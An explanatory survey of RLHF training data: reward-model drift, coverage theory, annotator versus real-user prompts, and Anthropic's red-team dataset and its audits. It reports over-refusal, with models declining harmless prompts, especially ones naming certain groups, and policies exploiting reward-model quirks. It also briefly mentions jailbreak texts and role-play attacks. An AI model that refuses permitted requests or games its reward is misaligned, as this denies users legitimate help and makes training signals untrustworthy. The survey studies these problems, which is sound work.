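Adding prompts can even lower performance. *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that performance dropped noticeably when the researchers increased the amount of newly collected training data from 10% to 20% or 50%. They interpreted this as a sign that good training prompts are scarce.

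Even so, datasets have kept growing. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a collection of 40 million preference pairs, of which 26 million remained after curation. At Llama 2's estimated price, 40 million human comparisons would cost about $226 million. But the Skywork team combined human checking with judgements by language models guided by the human preferences, so the total is a poor measure of how many decisions people made. *Limited Preference Data?* (2025) calls the cost of human data a heavy bottleneck for training good reward models, and proposes creating artificial examples from a language model's internal representations.

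### Why comparisons go out of date

Reinforcement learning pushes a language model toward answers that score higher than most of those the annotators compared. The reward model was trained on few such answers, so its scores become less reliable just as training depends on them more. Bai and colleagues give an example of how wrong a reward model's scores can be on unfamiliar material. Researchers wrote two answers by hand to a question about how US presidential elections work. One admitted to not knowing, and the other gave a polished explanation with wrong figures, including a total of 270 electors, which is the number needed to win. The reward model scored the polished answer much higher, possibly because it had been trained only on answers written by models.

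To test how far they could trust the scores, the Anthropic researchers split about 140,000 comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a language model against one reward model and used the other only to check the results. At first the two gave similar scores. After about 150,000 training samples, the reward model used in training began to give higher scores than the other, because training had begun to favour answers that exploited the peculiarities of its half of the data. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem than smaller ones.

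This test could easily understate the problem. Both halves contained judgements by the same annotators on answers from the same models, so both reward models could overrate the same bad answer and the test would not detect it. The researchers acknowledge this and say that a more rigorous test is to have people compare versions of the language model from different stages of training. When they did this in a later experiment, crowdworkers' preferences did not match the reward model's predictions.

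To address this, they kept collecting data. Roughly once a week for about five weeks, they gave crowdworkers newly trained models to talk to, added the resulting comparisons to the old ones, and trained new reward models and language models on the combined data. They ran several versions at once because reinforcement learning tends to make a model's answers more alike, which could have made the new data less varied.

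The newer comparisons were harder to predict. The final reward model matched crowdworkers' choices in 74% of comparisons from the earliest model, 70% from an intermediate stage, and 67% from the weekly models. At the intermediate stage, a reward model had picked each answer the crowdworkers saw as the best of several, usually 16. As with Meta's later batches, each new label was probably less certain, even though it was more necessary.

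A controlled experiment suggests that the fresh data was worth collecting. The researchers trained one model on about 44,000 comparisons from the earliest stage and another on about 15,000 from each of the three stages, keeping the totals and training settings the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the second model. Better annotators may explain some of the advantage, since the researchers thought the quality of their workforce had probably improved during the project.

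Both models in this experiment trained only on helpfulness data, and the weekly collection included no red-team work, so the experiment gives no direct evidence about how quickly safety data goes out of date. There is some reason to expect trouble, however, because when training overshot on harmlessness in an earlier run, the language model's harmlessness scores reached the upper end of the range in the comparison data.

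### A formal condition for coverage

Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, argue that collecting all the comparisons once, from fixed models, uses expensive human feedback inefficiently. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out mathematically what such a fixed dataset has to cover. Write π(y | x) for the probability that a model gives answer y to prompt x, and π_ref(y | x) for the same probability under the starting model. In their main analysis, the starting model also produces the answers that annotators compare. Global coverage requires a finite number C such that

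π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ≤ C

for every model π that training could produce, every prompt x that can occur and every answer y. In words, training must never make an answer more than C times as likely as it was when the comparisons were collected. If the starting model writes a particular robbery plan once in a million replies, and a trained model could write it every time, C has to be at least a million.

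Local coverage is a weaker condition. The ratio has to stay below a limit, C_ε, only for models that remain close to the starting model. The measure of closeness is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence,

KL(π, π_ref) = average of log[π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where the average runs over prompts and over the answers that π itself gives. Local coverage applies only to models whose divergence is at most ε. Since it considers fewer models, C_ε is never larger than C.

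Song and colleagues proved that local coverage is enough for standard RLHF, provided the reward model's scores stay within fixed bounds. If e is the reward model's average squared error on answers like those in the comparisons, the trained model falls short of the best possible one by at most a constant times C_ε√e, measured as reward minus the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons without a separate reward model, has a similar guarantee with C in place of C_ε, but needs global coverage.

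Suppose that when asked for a robbery plan, the starting model refuses half the time, explains the risks the other half, and never gives a plan. The comparisons imply that the ideal mix is 30% refusals and 70% explanations. A model that gives 27% refusals, 63% explanations and 10% robbery plans has the same ratio of refusals to explanations, so its loss under direct preference optimization is the same. Standard RLHF has the model generate answers during training and penalises divergence from the starting model on those answers, so it would penalise the robbery plans.

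Song and colleagues call standard RLHF "online" because the model keeps producing fresh answers. A reward model scores these answers, so they need no new human judgements, unlike those in Anthropic's weekly collection. Some of the benefit of fresh answers is therefore available without more labels. Song and colleagues added a penalty, calculated on fresh unlabelled answers, to direct preference optimization. On a summarisation task with a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the win rate judged by GPT-4 rose from 44.4% to 50.5%, and the divergence from the starting model fell from 69 to 49.

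In practice the guarantees are loose. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token answers. The starting model must give at least one of them a probability of 10⁻⁴⁷ or less, so if training could produce any model at all, C would be at least 10⁴⁷. Local coverage can give a much smaller constant, but C_ε can still grow exponentially with the permitted divergence. For scores between -R and R and a penalty of weight β, the theorem permits a divergence of up to 2R/β. With Anthropic's weight of 0.001 and scores between -1 and 1, that would be 2,000, although Bai and colleagues usually measured less than 100.

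Extra comparisons reduce e, the error on familiar kinds of answers, though the theorem doesn't specify how many a developer should buy. In simple statistical models, e is inversely proportional to the number of comparisons, and halving the bound on the shortfall takes four times as many. Halving C_ε would also halve the bound, and a developer might do that by comparing answers closer to the ones the trained model will give. But both conditions cover only prompts that can occur in the training distribution, so meeting them does nothing for subjects missing from those prompts.

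## How annotators' prompts differ from what users ask

Before its first release, a model has no users to supply prompts, though users seem to be the best source. Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem even though OpenAI already had customers. Those customers were using GPT-3, which continued text and was poor at following instructions, so they seldom wrote instructions for it. Someone who wanted keywords for an article might paste in the article, type "Keywords:" and let the model continue. OpenAI needed prompts phrased as requests, so it paid annotators to write them.

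Consent and privacy limit what a developer can do with the messages people send to a model. For InstructGPT, OpenAI took customers' prompts only from its Playground, a web page for trying out models, where a notice told customers that their prompts could be used for training. It left out messages from customers' own products, where informed consent was harder to get, and removed training prompts that contained personally identifiable information. Removing those prompts protects people, but it probably also excludes many of the requests in which users have the most at stake, such as a letter to a landlord or a question about a relative's illness.

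The largest companies now have far more user conversations to draw on. OpenAI may train on individuals' ChatGPT conversations unless they opt out, according to its *How your data is used to improve model performance*, updated in March 2026. The company doesn't train on Temporary Chats, and by default it excludes data from business customers. Researchers elsewhere have much less data. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) explain in *LMSYS-Chat-1M* that companies often withhold users' prompts for competitive reasons.

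### InstructGPT's two sources of prompts

OpenAI's annotators wrote three kinds of prompt. For plain prompts, they made up varied tasks of their own choosing. For few-shot prompts, they wrote an instruction and several worked examples, such as "Give the sentiment for a tweet" followed by tweets marked positive or negative. For user-based prompts, they worked from what people on the waiting list for OpenAI's service had said they wanted to do. To protect the applicants' privacy, one annotator first rewrote their applications as vague task descriptions, and others then wrote prompts to match, guessing at what a user might type.

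The balance between annotators' and customers' prompts changed from one training stage to the next:

| Training data | Prompts by annotators | Prompts by customers |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 |
| Rankings for the reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 |

Annotators wrote 89% of the prompts paired with demonstrations, 20% of those paired with rankings and none of those used in reinforcement learning. The first model trained on annotators' prompts went into beta testing in early 2021, and the customers who tried it supplied most of the later prompts. To keep a few heavy users from dominating, the researchers accepted at most about 200 prompts from each organisation and dropped prompts that began with the same long passage.

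In the demonstration data, the median prompt was 324 tokens long if an annotator wrote it and 67 if a customer did. Much of this difference probably comes from the few-shot format. A prompt with several worked examples is long, and the researchers reused each set of examples. From an instruction with K examples, they could make K training prompts, each asking for one of the answers and showing the other K - 1 examples. The median demonstration was 18 tokens for annotators' prompts and 39 for customers', as one would expect if many of the annotators' tasks called for a one-word answer like "positive".

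Annotators also marked 0.9% of the demonstration prompts as sensitive, compared with 6.9% of the reward-model prompts. OpenAI used this label for anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political content. If the 0.9% rate held across all the demonstration data, only about 115 sensitive prompts had a demonstrated answer.

Ouyang and colleagues don't give separate rates of sensitive prompts for annotators and customers, but the share of prompts from each source allows a rough estimate. If annotators had written no sensitive prompts, 8.0% of customers' prompts in the demonstration data and 8.6% in the reward-model data would have to be sensitive to produce the reported rates. These two figures are close, so nearly all the sensitive prompts could have come from customers.

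Ambiguous prompts made up 5.1% of the demonstration data and 7.9% of the reward-model data. If a is the percentage of annotators' prompts that were ambiguous and c is the percentage for customers, and each is the same in both datasets, then

0.888a + 0.112c = 5.1

0.199a + 0.801c = 7.9

About 4.6% of annotators' prompts are unclear, compared with 8.7% of customers' prompts. A person inventing a task knows what they mean and usually writes it down, while a customer may type an incomplete request. One of the realistic examples OpenAI made up to illustrate customers' prompts reads only "start with where".

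These estimates are rough because the researchers changed the list of features to record while the project was under way. Not every prompt was checked for every feature, and annotators may have followed different instructions early on than they did later. This could explain all of the modest difference in ambiguity. It is less likely to explain a sevenfold difference in sensitive material, especially since people inventing tasks for an employer have little reason to bring up sex or politics.

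### Academic tasks and customers' requests

Developers can also avoid writing new prompts by reusing academic datasets. FLAN and T0 are two large public collections of these datasets, with instructions added to tasks like classifying a review or answering a question about a passage. Ouyang and colleagues fine-tuned the largest GPT-3 model on about a million examples from each collection. They tested both models, along with InstructGPT, on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Annotators compared each model's answers with those of a baseline, a GPT-3 model fine-tuned only on the InstructGPT demonstrations. They preferred InstructGPT's answers to the baseline's 73.4% of the time, compared with 29.8% for the FLAN model and 26.8% for the T0 model.

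InstructGPT had an advantage over the FLAN and T0 models because it had also been trained with reinforcement learning. The baseline is a fairer comparison because, like FLAN and T0, it had only learned to imitate examples. It was trained on about 13,000 demonstrations and won at least 70% of the time against these models, which were trained on a million academic examples.

The researchers' main explanation is that academic datasets favour tasks that are easy to grade automatically, such as classification and questions with a known answer. These tasks made up only about 18% of customers' use. About 57% of customers' prompts asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which is much harder to grade that way. The researchers also thought it is hard for academic datasets to match the variety of real requests. *The Shifted and The Overlooked* (2023) likewise reports "a conspicuous gap" between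 academic benchmarks and real conversations.

However, the test also favoured the baseline in other ways. The baseline's demonstrations came from the same team of annotators that judged the answers, and some of its prompts came from the same service as the test prompts. Academic answers also tend to be short, which judges could dislike even when the task is familiar. So we can't tell from the result how much of the gap came from the prompts.

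Annotators only imagined what customers might want, but their prompts were close enough to real ones to be useful for training. They made up 89% of the baseline's training prompts, and the baseline answered customers' prompts much better than a model trained on a million academic examples did.

### Written datasets and recorded conversations

Public datasets allow a broader comparison. In 2023, employees of the software company Databricks wrote Dolly, about 15,000 prompts and answers. Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, commissioned No Robots, about 10,000 examples by skilled annotators. The annotators invented the individual requests, but the mix of tasks came largely from OpenAI's early customers, because No Robots follows InstructGPT's categories in nearly the same proportions. OpenAssistant is a larger project by unpaid volunteers. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023) describes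 how more than 13,000 of them completed 625,000 small tasks, including writing prompts and writing or ranking replies. The volunteers knew that everything they wrote would become public.

Other researchers recorded real use by offering a free chatbot in return for the right to publish the conversations. Zheng and colleagues collected a million conversations with 25 models between April and August 2023, from visitors who accepted the website's terms of use. For *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected conversations with OpenAI's models for just over a year, from users who didn't need an account but had to accept a data-sharing agreement and then confirm it. A third collection, ShareGPT, consists of ChatGPT conversations that users chose to post online.

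Zhao and colleagues compared these datasets using the same token counter and the same OpenAI moderation tool, which flags content such as sexual material, harassment and violence:

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Exchanges per conversation | Tokens per user message | User messages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | Company employees | 1.00 | 110 | 0.00% |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 2.34 | 33 | 0.53% |
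| ShareGPT | Users who posted their chats | 3.51 | 94 | 0.16% |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Users of a free website | 2.02 | 70 | 3.08% |
| WildChat | Users of a free website | 2.54 | 296 | 6.05% |

The datasets differ most clearly in the last column. The tool flagged WildChat's user messages more than eleven times as often as OpenAssistant's, and almost never flagged Dolly's. The rate for LMSYS-Chat-1M is also well above those for the written datasets, though it comes from a sample of only 1,000 conversations. ShareGPT's low rate suggests that who will see the messages matters as well as who writes them, since people are unlikely to post embarrassing conversations online.

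Length is a less reliable guide. Real users wrote longer messages than OpenAssistant's volunteers, but Dolly's prompts are longer on average than those in two of the three collections of real conversations, and InstructGPT's annotators wrote longer prompts than its customers. A few very long messages also raise WildChat's average, and the standard deviation is 1,609 tokens, more than five times the mean. Careful writing doesn't prove that a prompt is artificial either. *Templated or fully synthetic?* (2026) notes in its instructions for human raters that many real requests are for help with writing, and can be "formal, detailed, and polished".

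The number of exchanges also varies with how the researchers collected the data. Dolly has no follow-up questions, whereas OpenAssistant's average is close to WildChat's. Newer conversations may be longer. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports a median of 8 turns in its own collection, compared with 2 in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. It appears to count each message as a turn, so 8 turns would be about four exchanges. A harmful purpose can emerge gradually over a conversation, and a dataset of single requests has no examples of this for a model to learn from.

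Zhao and colleagues also tested coverage. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on the opening prompts from one dataset and measured how well it predicted the prompts in another. The model should predict them better if the two datasets contain similar prompts. Apart from models trained on the test datasets themselves, the one trained on WildChat was best at predicting prompts from OpenAssistant and ShareGPT. It also came close to the best score on Dolly. In a separate map of prompts by meaning, WildChat covered nearly all the areas that the other datasets covered, as well as areas they didn't.

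This suggests that real use includes most of what annotators think of, plus things they don't. Some of WildChat's advantage may come from its size, because the researchers trained on 70% of each dataset and WildChat is far larger than Dolly or OpenAssistant. A fairer test would train each model on the same number of prompts.

There is also evidence of similarity. In *A Survey of LLM Prompt Datasets*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) examined seven datasets and found that Dolly, OpenAssistant and ShareGPT overlapped in meaning and were about equally varied. OpenAssistant and ShareGPT had the most similar vocabulary of any pair. But these three are general collections, and the other datasets included specialised ones on medicine and business, which would make any two general datasets look alike. Uncommon subjects also have little effect on an average over thousands of prompts, so OpenAssistant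 could match ShareGPT's vocabulary almost perfectly and still contain very few questions from people in distress.

### What people bring to a chatbot

Companies can learn what users want without having staff read their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for doing this. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details, and the system groups similar summaries. A model then describes each group. The system discards groups drawn from too few people or conversations, and a model checks the remaining descriptions for private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio put 94% in the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, roughly the estimated price of nine of Llama 2's human preference comparisons.

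Tamkin and colleagues applied the method to a million conversations on Claude.ai. Web and mobile app development was the largest category, at over 10% of conversations. There were also thousands of narrower groups, including requests for dream interpretations, help with traffic flow and a game master for Dungeons & Dragons-style adventures. Annotators asked to invent "an arbitrary task" would probably not think of many of these. Some also matter for over-refusal. A game master has to describe a lot of fighting, for example, and a model that has never seen such a request may mistake it for a violent one.

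OpenAI's users had different priorities. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) found that practical guidance, seeking information and writing accounted for nearly 80% of conversations, while computer programming accounted for only about 4% of messages. The share of messages unrelated to work had grown from 53% to more than 70%. OpenAI's summary of the study, *How people are using ChatGPT*, classifies 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as asking the model to do something and 11% as expressing something, usually personal reflection or play.

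InstructGPT's customers mostly wanted text written for them, so a dataset that matched their requests in 2021 would be a poor match for what ChatGPT users ask for now. Use has kept changing since 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that making, analysing or finding images and other media had become the fastest-growing use, accounting for 7.8% of messages. The text-only datasets that annotators wrote in 2023 can't cover these requests.

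Uses also differ between countries. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a separate study of conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, found that health and wellness was a prominent personal use in all four. Nigerians also often wanted creative writing or information on current affairs, Pakistanis wanted translation between Urdu and English or asked about religion, and Brazilians used it to reflect on their own lives. Annotators living in one or two countries may not think of such requests, or know what counts as a careful answer to a religious question in Pakistan.

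People who ask about their own health or family have a stake in the answer that someone paid to invent such a question lacks. The effect is hard to measure, but experiments with assigned topics give some idea of it. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes a trial that assigned some participants a personal topic to discuss each day and others an impersonal one. The first group's conversations were mostly emotional support, small talk and advice, while the second group mainly wanted explanations and ideas. So a developer can get emotional conversations by asking for them, but the number will depend more on the instructions than on what people would bring up themselves.

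Assigned subjects can also make people less interested. *SimulatorArena* (2025) found that giving people random maths problems or writing topics led to shallow, generic conversations. The study let participants choose a problem or topic instead, and the conversations averaged more than 20 minutes. A developer could similarly ask annotators to bring their own real problems. This would probably make the prompts more realistic, but would also bring back the privacy concerns that using annotators was supposed to avoid.

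Relationships and personal reflection made up about 1.9% of the messages that Chatterji and colleagues classified. At ChatGPT's 2025 volume, that share amounts to nearly 50 million messages a day. If annotators' prompts matched real use, few would cover these topics, though a bad answer to one could do more harm than a bad answer to a request to shorten an email.

### Logs have gaps too

Each record of real use covers the people who used one service, under the terms it offered. Tamkin and colleagues compared Claude.ai conversations with two large public collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Coding made up 15% to 25% of conversations in all three, but WildChat contained many requests to write prompts for image generators, and LMSYS-Chat-1M had more conversations that tested the models' abilities and limits. Visitors to the LMSYS website could compare two anonymous models, which probably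 encouraged them to test the models.

WildChat's free access also attracted an unusual mix of users. In a sample of its English conversations, 62% were requests for creative writing or help with writing. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) found that Australian WildChat users did more writing and self-expression, and sought less practical guidance, than the users in OpenAI's global figures. WildChat's unusual mix of users may also explain some of the excess of toxic messages. Sexual content accounted for 88.5% of the user messages that the moderation tool flagged, and some users brought ready-made texts for getting around a model's safety training. One such text appeared 3,903 times, from only 211 users.

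Some traffic is automated. Zheng and colleagues found groups of near-identical messages that somebody had probably submitted with a script, and they warn that their topic figures may not reflect real use. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes huge spikes in the later part of an expanded WildChat dataset and uses only conversations from before September 2024 to avoid most of this activity. Training on the whole dataset could teach a model to serve a few people's scripts.

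People also adjust their requests to the model they are using. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, the moderation tool flagged something the user wrote in 23% of conversations with Vicuna-33B, an open model that usually complied with flagged requests. The figure was 5% for GPT-4 and 3% for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, which rarely complied. A few heavy users could explain much of the gap, but it is plausible that people take such requests to models they expect to answer. Logs of conversations with a cautious model may therefore contain few of the requests that a more permissive model would receive.

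OpenAI's own data is much larger but also has gaps. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, updated in October 2026, leaves out business accounts and its coding agent, Codex, so it probably understates business and technical use. For an earlier release of the data, OpenAI also excluded people who had opted out of training, those who gave their age as under 18, and deleted chats. These exclusions protect people, but someone who has confided something painful may be more likely than most to delete the conversation, and models also need to answer teenagers safely.

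Paying users for their existing conversations is another way to get consent. *When AI Becomes Hard to Understand* (2026) uses more than 1.1 million prompts from 2,626 people in the United States who agreed to share their ChatGPT and Gemini histories with a market-research panel. They wrote most of these prompts for their own purposes, so the prompts are more natural than assigned ones. But the sample includes only people willing to sell their chat histories, and some may have held back once they knew somebody would collect them. *ShareChat* (2025) covers conversations from five services, although in one of its analyses 72% came from ChatGPT and fewer than 1% from Claude.

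InstructGPT's customers were a narrow group too. For most of the project, they came off a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees and their contacts. Ouyang and colleagues say these customers did not represent all users of language models, or everyone affected by them. Replacing annotators' prompts with customers' prompts therefore made the data more representative of OpenAI's early customers, who may not have been much like the people who later used ChatGPT.

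### Requests too rare to wait for

Even a perfect record of everyone's use would be a poor source of some safety prompts. Suppose that one message in 100,000 asks for a particular kind of dangerous help. The probability that a random sample of n messages contains no such request is

(1 - 1/100,000)ⁿ

If a type of request appears once in every 100,000 messages, a random sample of 33,000 messages, about the number of ranked prompts in InstructGPT's data, has a 72% chance of containing no examples of it. A developer would need about 300,000 messages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, and a single example would teach a model very little about the different ways people might phrase the request.

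Even familiar safety topics can be rare in logs of real conversations. In a million LMSYS conversations, the moderation tool flagged 33,968 for sexual content and only 863 for self-harm. The tool misses some harmful messages, so these counts are probably low, but a random sample of 10,000 conversations would contain, on average, only about nine flagged for self-harm. Ordinary requests are also divided among many topics. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) found 600 groups of topics in its users' prompts, the largest with only about 1% of the total.

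Privacy methods make rare requests even harder to find. Clio discards small groups of conversations so that nobody can identify the people in them, which would also hide a handful of people asking about a new kind of weapon. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which is about extracting private information from Clio's summaries, gives 50 conversations as an example of the minimum group size. A developer could lower the minimum for safety work, but that would increase the risk to privacy.

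Developers therefore have good reason to write dangerous prompts deliberately, as Anthropic did when it hired red-team workers, and to include far more of them than users would send. Tamkin and colleagues see monitoring real use as a complement to such testing, which can only look for problems that somebody has already thought of. Annotators could use a summary of real conversations to identify subjects they have neglected, much as OpenAI used its waiting-list applications for the user-based prompts. They would still have to imagine how someone with a real reason to ask would phrase the question.

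## What paid red-teamers leave out

Anthropic's red-team workers had to imagine what people with bad intentions would ask, and the variety of the resulting dataset depends heavily on what about 50 of them thought to try. Between November 2021 and June 2022, Ganguli and colleagues collected 38,961 conversations from 324 workers. About 50 of those workers wrote roughly 80% of the conversations, or about 620 each, compared with about 28 for each of the others.

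### Who wrote the attacks

All the workers lived in the United States. Of the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 described themselves as white, ten as Black, three as Asian and one as Hispanic. None gave an age under 25, only two were 65 or older, and 106 reported no disability. Ganguli and colleagues reported that 66% had at least a college degree, twice the national figure. The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't check whether people from different backgrounds wrote different attacks.

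Workers were told to make the model say "obnoxious, offensive, and harmful things" and given a few example topics, but otherwise had to rely on their own creativity. Under piece rates, thinking up something new cost most of them money. Someone who finished a $7.50 set of five conversations in ten minutes instead of thirty would make $45 an hour instead of $15. Some workers turned to templates, such as a request for an insult in which they changed only the target and the first letter. With 20 targets and 26 letters, that template yields 520 prompts, which would all count towards the size of the dataset, though a reward model would learn little from the last few hundred.

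### Common and rare harms

Reviewers tagged a random sample of 1,000 conversations, using a list of 20 categories, to find out what kinds of harm the workers had tried to elicit. The five most common were discrimination and injustice, hate speech and offensive language, violence and incitement, non-violent unethical behaviour such as lying or cheating, and bullying and harassment. Child abuse, self-harm, sexual exploitation and trafficking, terrorism and organised crime, and animal abuse were less common. Reviewers also used the tag "Other" often, so the 20 categories didn't describe everything the workers had tried.

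The task probably explains much of this pattern. The instructions mentioned offensive content, which is easy to think of and turn into a template. Workers could also avoid subjects that disturbed them. These factors have little to do with how serious a harm is or how often real users bring it up.

Ganguli and colleagues identified several gaps in their own dataset. Their models had learned some Python, but nobody in the dataset asked for a harmful computer program. Anthropic's staff had found that they could get harmful answers by asking a model to play a malevolent character, but the released data contained no such attacks. Some workers asked for dangerous technical instructions but may not have known enough to judge the replies, so the labels on those requests may be unreliable. The researchers suggested bringing in outside specialists and combining free exploration with a list of harms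 for people to work through.

The lack of software requests looks more serious beside the problems real users report. In *STAR* (2024), Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared a sample of Anthropic's red-team conversations with conversations that users of another company system had flagged for bad model behavior. They sorted both into 20 groups by meaning. The group for software and image analysis contained 426 of the 3,165 flagged conversations but only one of Anthropic's 3,767.

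### How choosing the worse answer made models evasive

Anthropic combined its red-team comparisons with comparisons about helpfulness to make what researchers call the helpful-and-harmless dataset. Bai and colleagues collected it in three stages:

| Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Early model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several answers, chosen by a reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
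| Weekly models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | 0 |

The red-team share fell from nearly half to nothing as the models improved. Red-teamers continued each conversation from the more harmful answer, whereas workers on the helpfulness task continued from the better one. Bai and colleagues chose this design partly to explore the models' weaknesses as fully as possible, and partly because some workers in early versions of the experiment got confused and made mistakes when they had to provoke harmful behaviour but choose the least harmful reply.

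Suppose a red-teamer asks for help with a burglary. Answer A tries to talk them out of it, and answer B offers some tips. The red-teamer marks B as more harmful, and the reward model correctly learns to score A above B. But the conversation then continues from B, so both of the next answers follow a reply that has already helped. The data don't show how the model would have responded if the red-teamer had argued with answer A. In the later turns, the reward model mostly learns to prefer a bad answer to a worse one, and a vague or empty reply can easily count as the less harmful of the two.

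A language model could earn high scores in reinforcement learning by declining every request that looked risky. When Bai and colleagues plotted harmlessness and helpfulness scores separately, harmlessness had reached the upper end of its range in the comparison data, while helpfulness was still well within its own range. This overshoot led models to recommend therapy to anyone who sounded displeased.

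"Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" considers collecting more data to fill in the upper end of the harmlessness range. This would not have helped if the workers already regarded a flat refusal as the least harmful reply, because the model would have had nothing better to learn. The goal was for the model to behave more like a "hostage negotiator", explaining what was wrong with a request and perhaps persuading the person to drop it. The plan was to teach this by having workers choose the best reply instead of the worst, but the weekly rounds of data collection included no red-team work.

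*Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) attributed the assistant's evasiveness to crowdworkers' labels, which had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests. After one such request, the assistant could remain evasive for the rest of the conversation. For the new project, Anthropic told the workers comparing its models to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. It also replaced the human harm labels in its training data with a model's judgements.

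### What outside audits found

Anthropic made the dataset public, and by late 2024 other researchers had cited it more than 1,000 times and developers had trained more than 200 models on it, according to *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024). To find out what those models were learning to imitate, Chehbouni and colleagues read about 4,200 of the answers that counted as "harmless" because a red-teamer had marked the other answer as worse.

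The researchers considered only 11.8% of the chosen answers acceptable, meaning that the model declined for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were harmless only because the model had failed, for example by misunderstanding the question, repeating it or producing nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful but were chosen because the alternative was worse. The researchers labelled each answer only once, and a stricter or more lenient reader would get different percentages. But the acceptable share would have to be several times higher before the data contained many examples of the "hostage negotiator".

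Automated labelling found less harm. *SEAL* (2024) reports that 94% of the preferred answers and 90% of the rejected ones were harmless. These figures cover the whole dataset, about 73% of which is helpfulness comparisons. Even if every harmful preferred answer came from the red-team part, only about 21% of the preferred answers there would be harmful, half of Chehbouni and colleagues' estimate. The two audits must have used different thresholds for harm. In both, however, the preferred answer was often no safer than the rejected one, as one would expect from data that records only relative judgements.

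Chehbouni and colleagues found that the prompts also varied widely, from ones about violent crime to innocent questions, such as whether time flows only forward. The dataset doesn't mark how serious each prompt is, so training gives them all equal weight.

The researchers then trained three older models, which had little or no previous safety training, on different versions of the dataset. They measured refusals with XSTest, whose safe prompts superficially resemble unsafe ones. Models trained only on the helpfulness comparisons refused almost nothing, safe or unsafe. The table shows the results for the full dataset and for a filtered version that left out every prompt containing any of 50 identity terms, such as "Muslim" or "young".

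| Model | Full data: refused safe prompts | Full data: refused unsafe prompts | Filtered data: refused safe prompts | Filtered data: refused unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large | 33.7% | 61.2% | 23.2% | 49.2% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 44.2% | 17.2% | 39.3% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 62.5% | 21.4% | 59.3% |

The red-team data made all three models safer, but they also began refusing many harmless requests. The test counted phrases such as "I'm sorry" as refusals, and some of these were probably imitations of the failed answers in the data. The model based on GPT-2 began writing answers like "I'm so sorry I don't understand what you were asking". The word "sorry" appeared in 20% of its answers, compared with 0.1% when the researchers used only the helpfulness data.

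Filtering out identity terms reduced refusals of safe prompts in two of the three models, but it reduced refusals of unsafe prompts in all three, so part of the effect may come from training on less red-team data. A more direct test, in which the researchers substituted each identity term into XSTest's 50 prompts about discrimination, gives stronger evidence. The GPT-2 model refused 92% of the safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, but only 30% for "young" and 20% for "older". In the training data, "young" and "old" appeared more often in the helpfulness conversations, while "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the red-team ones. Pretraining may also have contributed to these associations. Still, a Black user with an ordinary question about discrimination would have received far less help from this model than an older user with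 the same question.

Al Hasan and Biswas found that newer models also protect groups unequally. The models strongly protected racial and religious groups, sometimes refusing harmless prompts that mentioned them, but attacks on disabled people got past their safeguards much more often. The pattern appeared in models from several developers. Al Hasan and Biswas suggest that safety datasets have concentrated on the most publicly prominent groups. They did not test that explanation, but it fits what little is known about who writes the data.

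### How harmless words become grounds for refusal

Better answers alone would not have solved over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* describes an experiment that kept toxic prompts from Anthropic's dataset but paired them with new refusals written by GPT-4o. The two larger models then resisted more than 90% of attacks, but the models also refused over 20% of harmless prompts that looked toxic. In a smaller model, the probability of refusing an ordinary prompt rose to about 10% during early and middle training. Since the new refusals were well written, the choice of prompts must be at least part of the cause.

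In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model can learn to refuse harmless phrases, which they call refusal triggers. Most of the words in a harmful request are harmless. A request for help faking a customer testimonial may include "Can you help me" and "create a video", and if every training example with those phrases ends in a refusal, the model can learn to refuse any request that contains them.

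In one test, GPT-4o rewrote each harmful training request to remove the harmful part while keeping as much of the rest as possible. A version of Llama 3 that other people had modified to refuse very little at first refused 3.6% of these rewritten requests. After training only on harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of the rewritten ones. Giving harmless examples 80% of the weight in training lowered the rate to 71%. The rate fell further, to 45%, for loosely reworded requests that shared less with the originals.

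If the explanation is right, harmless training examples should work best when they resemble the harmful ones. Xue and colleagues compared about 22,000 general instructions from Alpaca, a public dataset, with just 248 harmless requests based on the triggers:

| Test of the Llama 3 model | Before safety training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused school maths problems | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
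| Refused harmless prompts from OR-Bench's hard set | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
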